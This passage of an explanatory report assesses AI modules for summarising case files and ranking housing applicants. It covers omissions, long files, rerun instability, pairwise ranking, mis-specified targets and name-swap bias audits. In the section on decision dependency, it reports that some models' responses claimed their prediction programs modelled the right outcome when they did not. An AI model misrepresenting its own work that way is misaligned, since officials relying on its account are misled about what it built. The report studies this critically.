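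The omission figures need even more careful interpretation, because they probably include many facts that no reader needed. The ten models in *Synthetic Hospital* missed 45 to 62 per cent of the key findings. Seven physicians did the same task for 13 of the patients and scored 0.05 on average, on a scale that combines completeness with accuracy and runs up to 1. The best model scored 0.55. The physicians are very unlikely to have missed nearly everything that mattered. More likely, the list of key findings contained far more than a doctor would put in a summary.

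In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring the omissions that matter. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital stays and used software to find facts missing from the summaries. Two doctors then judged whether the software's top ten candidates for each stay were clinically meaningful omissions. On average, each summary had 5.6 omissions that at least one doctor confirmed. There may have been more, since the doctors saw only ten candidates per stay, but requiring both doctors to agree would have lowered the figure.

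The choice of standard can also greatly change the measured error rate. Fox and colleagues found a verified error in 31 per cent of the scribes' notes, or 25 per cent if they ignored invented names, sexes and dates, which a link to the patient's record might have prevented. When they varied how strictly reviewers had to judge a sample of the notes, the share with an error ranged from 28 to 97 per cent. In their census, omissions made up 23 per cent of the errors and additions 29 per cent, contrary to the usual pattern. An agency whose supplier reports "3 per cent errors" therefore has to ask what the supplier counted as an error and how strictly it judged.

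Summaries written by people also contain errors. In the comparison of AI and clinicians' summaries, raters preferred the AI version in 25 of 70 cases, and one clinician's summary had a significant omission. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe company that found hallucinations in 31 per cent of its AI notes and 20 per cent of physicians' notes for the same visits.

Nearly all of these measurements come from medicine. Administrative files have been studied less, although some of the asylum summaries in the UK Home Office's own trial failed. The evidence is also mostly in English. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026) cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries in which 87 per cent used only English text. Translation can introduce further errors in negations or dates before the module receives the file, and an English-speaking official may be unable to check the translation against the original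 letter.

### Do long files still cause trouble?

The oldest limit was how much text a model could process at once. The tool that Kahl and colleagues tested could handle 8,192 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 6,000 English words, including the summary it wrote. In one case it could take in only two of the patient's notes. Models released since then accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the housing office's 60 pages would fit easily.

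A model can use a file poorly even when the file fits in its context window. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which accuracy dropped by more than 30 per cent when the relevant passage was in the middle of the text instead of at the start or end. That experiment used GPT-4 and its contemporaries, but newer models have the same weakness. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses among fixed answers. All three made least use of evidence near the middle. Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5 per cent on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5 per cent at around 20,000, though the longer examples may also have been harder in other ways.

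Models can also fabricate more when the input is longer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and every one did worse on the longer inputs. When asked about people or things that the documents never mentioned, GLM 4.5 Air made up an answer 3 per cent of the time with the shorter input and 12 per cent with the longer one. An official who asks whether a file mentions a second property could get a false yes just because the file is long.

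The newest models do improve on this. In *WildTrace* (2026), a test of reasoning over whole documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75 where Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 61, and most systems' scores fell gradually as documents got longer instead of collapsing. *VELD-QA* (2026) compared giving a model every page of a long document with fetching only the three pages that looked most relevant. Five of the nine models did worse with every page. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did better, by 5 to 8 points on documents of up to 100 pages but by no more than 3.5 points on longer ones. Even the best results with every page were 2 to 5 points below the results when models were given exactly the right pages.

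For 60-page files, then, an office with one of these newer models might do best to skip retrieval and supply the whole file. Automatic retrieval missed at least one necessary page in about one in seven of the *VELD-QA* questions that didn't involve charts. Results are worse for very long scanned documents. In *XL-DocBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 worked from machine-recognised text, which made the pages searchable, but it still had to find the right page and answered only 37 per cent of questions about single documents correctly.

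### Why a missing fact is harder to catch

Suppose the housing module's summary makes 20 statements, each with a source link to the passage cited as support. An official who takes half a minute to check each link could check them all in ten minutes. That would expose most fabrications, but to rule out an omission she would still have to spend two hours reading the full file.

AI judges also have difficulty noticing missing facts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), by the team behind the scribe census, reports a test in which AI judges scored correct notes and flawed copies against the transcript. Each flawed copy had one fact removed, added or altered. Guessing would give the flawed copy the lower score half the time. Eight judge designs did so 79 to 94 per cent of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63 per cent of the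 time when one was missing. Fox and colleagues work for a company that evaluates AI systems, and the judge it uses in its own business did no better on omissions, at 52 per cent.

Their explanation is that a false statement gives the judge something to look up, while an omission does not. Results improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two versions flagged only 37 per cent of the notes with an omission, along with 6 per cent of the correct ones. Omissions were especially hard to detect when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note, because the remaining mention masked the gap.

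People may not show the same gap. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. Reviewing these messages is a different task from reviewing a 60-page file, so the comparison is loose. But it suggests that reviewers miss many false statements they could have checked. Fabrications are easier to catch than omissions only if the reviewer opens the file.

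Source links make that checking quicker, though the case for them rests more on reasoning than on trials. An official who followed a link would see a reversed negation at once, but would see a recognition error only if the link opened the original scan or recording, since the converted text contains the same mistake. When the model fills a gap in the file, a missing link can alert the official, provided the system can leave the link out instead of attaching the nearest passage. Links can mislead when documents conflict. "Arrears: £600" might link correctly to the landlord's letter, and the official would have no reason to look for the applicant's receipt.

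Links from the summary's statements to pages in the file cannot reveal an omission, because an omitted fact has no statement to link from. The office could also mark every page that the summary does not cite. The official would then see that page 41 is uncited and could read the physiotherapist's letter there in two minutes. This would produce many false alarms, because most pages contain nothing decisive, and it would not catch a missing fact if the summary cites the same page for something else.

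Lin and colleagues' software applies this idea more selectively. It learned from 5,000 hospital stays which sentences in the notes doctors tend to include in their own summaries. For a new patient, it ranks every sentence and shows the highest-ranked ones that the AI summary doesn't cover, in under 20 seconds and for at most 13 cents on average. An agency with an archive of old files and caseworkers' summaries could train something similar. But such software can only learn what people used to include. If the housing office's caseworkers had always skipped physiotherapists' letters, it would skip them too.

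## Does the same case get the same answer?

A household's place in the queue can change even when its file stays the same. The housing office might run the module again the next day and get a different score. A manager might reword the instruction, or a clerk might scan the medical letters first instead of last. The office might switch to another model, or its supplier might update the current one without notice. The office has to measure each of these effects separately because the remedies differ. For instance, averaging several runs reduces the variation between them, but it can't show whether a different wording would have changed the queue.

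### Why two runs can differ

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "approve" has a probability of 0.55 and "refuse" 0.45, the applicant's result is close to a coin toss. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours more likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely one.

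Setting the temperature to 0 should remove the randomness, but some remains. Computers round their sums slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they process together. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these differences hardly matter for probabilities near 0 or 1 but matter a good deal between 0.2 and 0.8. An agency that runs the model on its own computers can control most of this variation. Hosted services often add more, according to studies that *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) cites. Some don't let users set the temperature. Simpson and colleagues could set it to 0 for the Claude models but not for the GPT-5 family.

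Models give the same answer each time in most cases, but their answers to close cases can change. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) asked models to choose between two options for a patient, in 50 cases, ten times each. The median model gave the same recommendation in at least nine of the ten runs for 80 per cent of cases. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of chatbot answers ten times at temperature 0. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 pairs, but on the other ten, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) chose two evenly matched chatbots so that many comparisons would be close, and 21 per cent of the individual results changed on a rerun.

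Legal disputes can be close too. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on 500 questions based on real cases, each with arguments for both parties. All three models sometimes picked a different winner when asked the identical question again, even at temperature 0. These models are now old, but an agency that uses a model to help with its hard cases should still expect some instability.

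### How comparisons become a ranking

Models tend to be unreliable when they rank a long list in one go. A common alternative is to show the model two files at a time, ask which household should come first, and combine the answers. The usual formula for this, called Bradley-Terry, gives each household *i* a strength s_i:

probability that i beats j = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

A household with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in three comparisons out of four.

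The office sees only the wins and losses, so it has to estimate each household's strength from them. *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) does this with a random walk between households. At each step, another household is picked at random from those the model has compared with the current one. The walk moves there with a probability equal to the share of their comparisons that the other household won, and otherwise stays put. Over many steps, the walk spends more time at households that win often, especially against strong opponents. Each household's score is the share of time the walk spends there.

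To see why this works, suppose households A, B and C have strengths 3, 2 and 1, and the visitor spends 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of her time at them. From A, she picks B half the time and then moves there with probability 2/5, so 1/2 × 1/2 × 2/5 = 1/10 of all her steps go from A to B. Steps from B to A make up 1/3 × 1/2 × 3/5, which is also 1/10. Steps between the other pairs balance too, so her shares of time stay in the same 3 : 2 : 1 ratio as the strengths.

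The method doesn't need every comparison. A thousand applicants form 499,500 pairs, but Negahban and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needs to grow only slightly faster than n log n, where n is the number of applicants. The proof assumes that the comparisons follow the formula, and a real model's comparisons might not.

### The St. Louis rankings

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on real records of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people who sought homelessness services in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. Each household had answered 35 to 54 questions on topics such as their health and where they slept, and the answers were used to calculate an official vulnerability score, the VI-SPDAT. To keep the records confidential, the researchers used only models that ran on their own computers, Meta's Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek's 7B chat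 model. Each model compared about 40 per cent of the pairs of households. The researchers used rank centrality to turn these comparisons into a ranking, then repeated the whole procedure.

They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

| Group | Llama: run 1 and run 2 | DeepSeek: run 1 and run 2 | Llama and VI-SPDAT (each run) | DeepSeek and VI-SPDAT (each run) |
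|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18, −0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07, −0.20 | 0.22, 0.17 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15, −0.16 | 0.06, 0.04 |

Agreement with a second official score, for medical frailty, was no better, at −0.03 to 0.16. Pokharel and colleagues also conclude that the models disagreed with each other, which is consistent with the table: Llama's rankings tended slightly to reverse the VI-SPDAT order, while DeepSeek's tended slightly to follow it. The answers that best predicted a household's rank changed from one run to the next, and a question left blank was often among the five most influential.

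An answer can differ from the VI-SPDAT's without being wrong. Critics say the tool is biased against some groups and oversimplifies people's needs. The instruction also asked which household to prioritise for transitional housing, without saying that the more vulnerable one should come first. Someone could reasonably choose the household likely to benefit most instead. But that can't explain why a model gave different answers to the same case.

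The researchers then checked which rankings best predicted who had received intensive help. They measured the probability that a household that got this help ranked above one that didn't, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT scored 0.69, Llama 0.62 and DeepSeek about 0.52. For families and young people, every ranking scored between 0.51 and 0.57. Caseworkers use discretion and can only offer the housing that is free that week, so none of the rankings could have predicted their allocations very well.

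In a separate experiment, eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged ten pairs of households that 458 online participants had judged in an earlier study. Each model mostly gave the same answer when it saw the same pair again, but across pairs it switched between favouring the household at higher risk of returning to homelessness and favouring the one at lower risk. The lay participants had done the same, but they were untrained, so the similarity is weak evidence that the models are suited to a caseworker's job. Both the participants and the models became much more consistent when they saw only the predicted risks.

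The same team repeated the ranking task a year later, and the rankings were much more consistent. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) used the same St. Louis records with Llama-3-8B again, a newer DeepSeek model and Qwen2.5-7B. The new instruction defined vulnerability and asked for a short reason, and the temperature was 0.1. This time the team measured agreement between runs with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was between 0.85 and 0.93, so about 4 to 7 per cent of pairs changed order between runs.

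For Llama-3-8B alone, Kendall's tau was 0.88 to 0.92 in the repeat, whereas its Spearman correlation had been 0.13 to 0.25 in *Street-Level AI*. Tau is usually the lower of the two measures, so the change of measure is unlikely to explain the increase. The model was the same both times, so the gain must have come from the procedure, although nobody tested the changes one by one. The low figures in *Street-Level AI* therefore describe one way of using small models and don't establish a limit on what such models can do. But the repeat did not compare its rankings with the official scores or with caseworkers' allocations, so the new rankings could be consistent but wrong.

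The repeat also counted loops, in which a model puts A above B, B above C and C above A. Random answers would produce a loop in one in four triples. The models' scores correspond to loops in about 2 to 5 per cent of triples. Qwen gave the steadiest rankings but tended to have the most loops, while Llama had the fewest. An office that checked only steadiness would therefore pick a different model from one that checked only loops.

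Pokharel and colleagues also report that the share of loops stayed level as the groups grew, and take this as a sign that the models' errors don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula. I doubt

 that this follows. They formed the smaller groups by drawing households at random from the full set, and a random draw leaves the average share of loops unchanged whatever causes them.

### Sixty places at the cut-off

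Suppose the housing office runs its module twice, and each run selects 300 of the 1,000 applicants for a home. If the two lists share 240 households, each list also has 60 that the other leaves out. One home in five then depends on which list the office uses, and the office could not discover this by running the module only once.

If the scores follow a bell curve, two lists of 300 that share 240 names correspond to a Spearman correlation of about 0.90, which a supplier could fairly call high even though the lists differ in 60 places. At Llama's correlation of 0.25 for single adults, the lists would share about 123 names, compared with 90 for two random lotteries. At the tau values in the repeat, roughly 15 to 32 of the 300 places would still depend on the run.

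Changes in rank matter most near the cut-off. A household that drops from 40th to 60th still gets a home, but one that drops from 290th to 310th misses out. Scores also tend to bunch in the middle of a list, so a very small change in score can move a household past dozens of others.

Some of this inconsistency may be harmless. If two households have equal need, chance is arguably as fair a way to choose between them as any, though the office should then draw lots openly. But a model can also give different answers because it has misread a file, and the household's need may then be far from the cutoff.

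Averaging several runs reduces random error. If the errors are independent between runs, averaging four runs halves their typical size, and the number of places that depend on chance falls from 60 to about 30, but the office pays for four times as many model calls.

A simpler option is to fix the random seed, the number that starts the software's sequence of random draws. With the same seed and the same computing set-up, the module repeats its output exactly, so two runs share all 300 names. This is useful in an appeal, because an official can reproduce what the original decision-maker saw. But the choice of seed is still arbitrary, and with a different one, a different sixty households would have got homes.

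A model can also give the same answer every time and be wrong. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked three models to pick out the genes that passed a statistical threshold. They returned nearly the same list every time, but some of the lists had no gene in common with the correct one. Simpson and colleagues found the same problem with eligibility rules. The spacecraft cases they reran came out wrong every time, so averaging the answers wouldn't have helped there either.

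### Rewording the question

Rewording a case, like rerunning it, mostly changes the answer when the case is borderline. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked models to label whether an automated checker could verify each of a set of requirements, then reworded the requirements without changing their meaning. Claude Opus changed its label on 33 per cent of the borderline items but only 5 per cent of the clear ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 44 and 7 per cent.

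*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna's average score barely changed across four versions of the instructions. But an average can stay the same while individual results change. If a new wording corrects ten households' results and makes ten others wrong, accuracy stays the same even though twenty households got a different result.

Firm rules seem to protect against irrelevant detail. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) added emotional stories to immigration cases decided by a fixed test, such as whether someone had filed for asylum within 365 days. Across eight models, outcomes shifted by only 0.8 percentage points. Llama-3-8B, the model from the St. Louis rankings, was the only one whose outcomes shifted by more than 3 points. This is little evidence of how models would apply a phrase like "good cause", where a moving story may be relevant.

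Changing the question affects a model's answer more than rephrasing it does. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, gave models the same puzzles that 150 people had answered. Four pirates divide ten items of treasure, and the model plays one of them and is told what each item is worth to that pirate. In some versions, the researchers asked the model whether its share was acceptable. In others, they asked whether it would keep its share or swap with another pirate, and they counted keeping it as a sign that the share seemed fair.

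| | Called the share acceptable | Kept the share when offered a swap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4-14B | 63% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 30% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |

Most of the models moved in the same direction as people, but DeepSeek-R1 moved in the opposite one. When the puzzle included how the other pirates had divided the rest, people's acceptance rose from 80 to 86 per cent, while GPT-5.6-Terra's fell from 33 to 19 per cent. Changing the story from pirates to siblings or refugees made little difference.

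Han and colleagues argue that accepting a share and declining a swap are different decisions, so a change in the answers is not simply a reaction to phrasing. The written reasoning of three models supports this. When the question was about a swap, the reasoning was mostly about the model's own gain, but when the question was whether a share was acceptable, it more often applied a fairness standard, such as whether the share was worth at least a quarter of the total.

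The housing office faces a similar choice. It could ask whether a family's present home is acceptable or which of two families is worse housed, and the two questions could produce different queues from the same files. The experiment doesn't show which question would work better for the office, because the pirates had no needs or disabilities and each judged its own share.

### Another model, or the same one after an update

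Two models can differ far more from each other than one model differs between runs. When models could see only their own share of a treasure, Gemma-3-27B found 4 per cent of shares acceptable and DeepSeek-70B found 77 per cent acceptable. Clear rules narrow the gap between strong models, but an agency that picks a cheap model can still get many wrong answers. Simpson and colleagues tested models on the English-language requirement for British citizenship. Every leading model they tested got all the cases right, while the small GPT-5-nano got 48.8 per cent right.

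There is much less evidence about updates. In the spacecraft cases, the same model name gave different answers in March and April, which is a warning, but the sample is small. An agency may not know which version it used. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes tests run with the label "jev-latest", which the supplier can point at a new version at any time. The main tests didn't record which version replied, and the researchers knew only because they had recorded it in a separate check that day. A housing office without such a record wouldn't know which version to rerun if an applicant appealed months later.

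### Does stated confidence predict mistakes?

If a module's confidence scores could identify its doubtful answers, the office could send those files to an official and save time on the rest. This requires calibration, meaning that stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. Of 200 recommendations made with 90 per cent confidence, 180 should be correct. If only 140 are, the module is overconfident.

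A module's confidence must not only be calibrated but also be lower on the files it gets wrong. A module that is right 83 per cent of the time and reports 83 per cent confidence on every file is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help the office choose which files to check.

The evidence on whether models can gauge their own certainty is weak. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) found that models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, struggled to do so on legal questions unless researchers adjusted their stated confidence afterwards. An agency can make this adjustment by testing the system on decided cases. If answers with a stated confidence of 90 per cent are right 70 per cent of the time, the agency treats a stated 90 per cent as 70 per cent.

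Newer work shows that a model's probabilities can predict which answers will change between runs. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the fixed-answer model Jev marked the same set of items five times. About 3 per cent of its verdicts on one test changed at least once, and in every such case the average probability was within 0.1 of an even split. But a model can also give the same wrong answer every time with high confidence, and a confidence filter would not catch that mistake.

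Filtering also creates a second cut-off. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found that models of this type repeated the same choice in 96 to 100 per cent of repeated calls, but the probabilities for those choices shifted a little. If the office sends every file below 0.80 to an official, a file that scores 0.79 today may score 0.81 tomorrow and not be sent.

### Do officials agree more often?

This counts against the module only if officials are more consistent, which is hard to establish. An official who sees the same file twice will probably remember it, so researchers usually compare different officials instead. That measures agreement between people with different training and habits, which is not equivalent to agreement between two runs of one model, since the runs can agree because they share the same error.

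*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) compared how experts (physicians and psychologists) and language models decided whether to grant disability certificates to people with neurodevelopmental disorders. The order of the information had no significant effect on either group, and the experts granted certificates slightly more often than the models. The study found inconsistency in both groups, so replacing the experts with a model would not have removed the problem.

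Disagreement among people also depends heavily on the task. The nurse and the specialists who checked the Korean insurance cases disagreed much less often than the two annotators of contract clauses. In the treasure puzzles, people agreed most with each other when a share was very small or very large, and models agreed best with people in those same cases. A high overall agreement rate may therefore mean only that most cases were easy.

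A module might still make officials more alike, as the Colorado tool did for unemployment adjudicators.

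## Does the module judge the right thing, and judge groups alike?

A module that gives a family the same score every day may still be scoring the wrong thing. The housing office's policy might be to house the households in greatest need first. But old files don't record true need, so a supplier who builds or tests a module on them has to use a substitute, such as what past officials decided, how much a household cost the council, or how serious its letters sound. Each measures need imperfectly. Past decisions include officials' mistakes, households that never got help cost the council little, and a skilled writer can make a modest problem sound desperate.

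*Target validity* is the match between what a module predicts and what the policy is meant to assess. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* uses the term "label bias" for a mismatch caused by using a biased substitute for that target.

### When cost stood in for need

The best-known example is a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of software that chose patients for extra care in the United States. The software predicted each patient's future healthcare costs and used them as a measure of health needs. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, explain that its cost predictions seemed well calibrated for both Black and White patients. But hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. As a result, Black patients were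 considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

Obermeyer's team estimated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, figures that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* repeats. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found nothing wrong. The study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, and the team later developed a fairer version.

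A few words in the instruction may change what a language model judges. In *FairFund-Bench* (2026), models divided money among people asking for aid. Under a plain instruction, the median model gave people whose hardship had outside causes $165 more than people who had brought it on themselves. The gap grew to $280 when the instruction asked who would benefit most, and to $381 when it asked who was most deserving. The benchmark labels the "benefit most" wording as "need", but the two can differ. A family with huge debts may be in greater need than its neighbours but get less lasting benefit from a small grant.

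### When past help hides the risk

Past decisions can distort even an accurate record. Suppose the housing office wants to know which households will end up in emergency accommodation within a year if it doesn't house them. It has records for 200 earlier applicants:

| Ended up in emergency accommodation | Housed | Not housed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families with a disabled child | 8 of 80 (10%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
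| Single adults | 1 of 10 (10%) | 27 of 90 (30%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |

A model trained on the last column would rank single adults as higher risk than families. Families appear lower-risk only because the office housed most of them.

Zhang and Coston call this *decision dependency*. They write Y for the recorded outcome, X for the facts on file, and Y(0) for what would happen without help. The office wants E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome without help for households with those facts. The last column gives E[Y | X], their average outcome under the decisions the office made.

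One remedy is to train only on households the office didn't house, which ranks the families first, at 60 per cent against 30. This works only if housed and refused households with the same recorded facts were otherwise alike, and if the office refused some households of every kind. If caseworkers housed the most desperate families for reasons that appear only in their notes, the 20 families they refused were better off to begin with, and 60 per cent is too low.

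Zhang and Coston tested whether language models would notice the problem when asked to write a prediction program. The models read no case files. They received a description of the task, a list of the columns in a table and ten example rows, in three settings:

- **Child welfare:** the chance of another report about a child within six months if hotline staff do not investigate. The records were synthetic, modelled on a screening system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.
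- **Healthcare:** a patient's costs without enrolment in a care programme, from synthetic data that Obermeyer's team had released.
- **Employment:** a person's earnings without job training, from modified records of a well-known American training experiment and a comparison group.

Within each setting, the researchers kept the correct target the same and varied how much the request said about it, in seven steps from the bare task to a full specification of the target, the assumptions and the method. They collected 9,240 responses from eleven OpenAI and Anthropic models, testing six in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the programs, and one author checked samples of its grades.

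| Programs that aimed at the right target | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare task | August | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| | September | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description of how help affects outcomes | August | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| | September | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Full specification | August | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| | September | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newest models needed a plain description of the setting and nothing more. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 31 of the 34 correct child-welfare programs from the bare task. The models may have done better on the employment dataset because causal inference researchers have studied it for decades, and the models may have learned from their papers.

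The models' written explanations were often better than their code. In 57 per cent of responses to the bare task, the September models described the child-welfare problem but left it in the program. Most of those responses warned that the program predicted outcomes under past decisions, but a warning helps only if someone reads it. When the request described the setting in plain language, 8 per cent of the August models' responses were misleading, compared with 0.15 per cent of the September models' responses. Nearly all the misleading August responses claimed that the program predicted the right outcome when it did not.

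A healthcare program that passed the test would still predict cost, so it could repeat the flaw that Obermeyer's team found. Zhang and Coston acknowledge this. They never ran the programs, so we don't know how far the wrong ones would have changed anyone's score. Fewer than 1 per cent of the patients in the healthcare data had enrolled in the programme, so for many patients the difference may be slight.

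A model also cannot determine what the policy is for. The employment test rested on the assumption that training should go to the people with the poorest prospects. An agency that wanted to help the people who would gain most would have to predict earnings with and without training and compare them. It should choose between these goals before anyone opens the software, because people tend to accept what an AI agent proposes. In an Anthropic experiment that Zhang and Coston cite, 92 per cent of expert analysts picked the outcome measure that their agent had been randomly told to favour.

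### How a file reflects the person behind it

Even if the module is judging the right thing, it can only judge from the written evidence it receives. Suppose two women live on the third floor and cannot climb stairs. One woman's solicitor explains in the policy's own terms why her flat is unsuitable. The other woman submits a short note, translated by her son, which says that stairs are "very hard". They have the same need, but the first has a much stronger file. Dialect, literacy and a doctor's choice of words can have the same effect.

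*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reviews several experiments on such details. In one, language models made racist decisions based on dialect alone. In emergency triage, where staff decide which patients to see first, a single sentence of stigmatising language made models favour less aggressive treatment. Another triage study compared the models' choices with what happened to the patients, and found that mentions of homelessness, psychiatric history or substance use led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance status did not. This should worry a housing office, since many of its files mention at least one of the first three.

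Most tests of this kind attach a label to an otherwise identical case. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) added phrases such as "Requires interpreter at triage" without changing the symptoms. This can show whether a model reacts to a patient's need for an interpreter, but not what information is lost when the interpreter is poor. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) comes closer to testing that loss, because it varies the style and format of the clinical text as well as the patient's gender.

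### Changing only the name

Researchers often test for racial or sex bias by submitting the same file under different names. Some earlier studies of hiring found that models favoured women and minorities, while others found that models penalised minority applicants.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports one of the larger recent tests. Five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, were given job applications, loan applications and descriptions of emergency patients. Each domain had 12 base profiles and 40 pairs of names. The models rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four.

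None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after adjustment for the number of comparisons. In hiring, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than White names on a five-point scale. The gap in shortlisting was 0.2 percentage points against Black names, with a margin of error from 0.5 points against to 0.2 in favour. Even a gap of 0.5 points would mean only two or three fewer people shortlisted out of 500 applicants with Black names. The order of the list seemed to matter at least as much as the name, since candidates listed first gained about a tenth of a rank.

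The ranking results for lending and triage are weaker, because the test could have missed a penalty as large as one found in *FairFund-Bench*. Triage is also a poor test of fairness if the right answer is unclear. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), which supplied the profiles, experts agreed on 67 per cent of triage labels, compared with 88 per cent in hiring and 92 per cent in lending.

Young and Matthews studied pain treatment, where human bias is well documented. In one emergency department, 45 per cent of women received an opioid, compared with 56 per cent of men with similar pain scores. The researchers gave 24 configurations of 17 models the same cases but varied the patient's race and sex, which were either stated or suggested by a name. After statistical correction, none of the 1,386 comparisons showed a difference, and every gap in pain ratings was within one point on a ten-point scale.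 The evidence on opioids is less conclusive because the first part of the study used only six cases and could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

The responses depended far more on the choice of model than on the patient. The White man used as the reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6 per cent of responses from one configuration and 93 per cent from another. An auditor who uses a single name to represent a group can be misled. In the same study, Google's small Gemma 3 model rated other patients' pain 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's, although both names stood for a White man.

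Young and Matthews cite their earlier triage audit, in which changing the patient's gender altered five models' answers in 10 to 44 per cent of cases. Some of that may be ordinary variation between runs. In another study they cite, six models changed their answers in 2.5 to 24 per cent of repeats on clinical tasks. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) checks for this by replacing "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", another Black woman's name. If that changes as many answers as a switch from female to male, gender is probably not the cause.

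These null results are reassuring about the effect of names in short, tidy profiles. They don't show that a module reading a 60-page file treats groups alike, because a group's disadvantage there may come from a thin medical record or a bad translation, which name-swap tests hold constant.

### Why deleting the name is not enough

Removing names, sex and nationality from a file before the module processes it may not prevent bias, because the rest of the text often reveals the same information. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), models identified ethnicity almost perfectly in anonymised résumés, mainly from the languages applicants listed. The models also inferred gender from hobbies and other activities.

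Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, removed the language clue by listing only English on all 620 résumés. Models still recovered the intended background 76 per cent of the time from descriptions of community work and interests. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but only 9 to 69 per cent of the time when the clues were subtle. The average therefore depends heavily on how obvious the researchers made the clues.

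Clues to a person's group can be small. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models. Even after the researchers made the wording gender-neutral, the neutral word *Fachkraft* ("specialist") appeared more often in the women's résumés. The clues to ethnicity were much weaker.

A model that can infer someone's background won't necessarily use it in its decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) examines this for surnames that models link with elite universities. When models were asked to score candidates' suitability out of 100, minority candidates' scores differed from Anglo candidates' by less than 0.13 points.

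They also show how a test's design can produce apparent bias. When the models had to pick one of two résumés, the results suggested that they selected minority candidates only 39 per cent as often as Anglo candidates. When the models could declare a tie, most did so in at least 94 per cent of comparisons, and the gap disappeared.

Deletion is also a problem in a housing office because disability, age or pregnancy may be the reason a household qualifies. If the software removed every sign of disability, it would remove the physiotherapist's letter. The office also needs a record of who belongs to which group, kept apart from the files, or it can't check whether the module treats the groups alike.

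### Which kind of fairness?

"Treating groups alike" can mean several things, and a module can satisfy one while failing another. Suppose the housing office has 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B. Somebody later establishes who truly needed a home, and the module's 300 choices turn out like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| In real need | 190 | 120 |
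| Given a home | 200 | 100 |
| In need, among those given a home | 160 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
| In need, among those refused | 30 (10%) | 40 (10%) |

This is fair by one standard, a form of calibration, because the module's answer means the same thing in both groups. In each group, four in five of the chosen households needed a home, as did one in ten of those refused.

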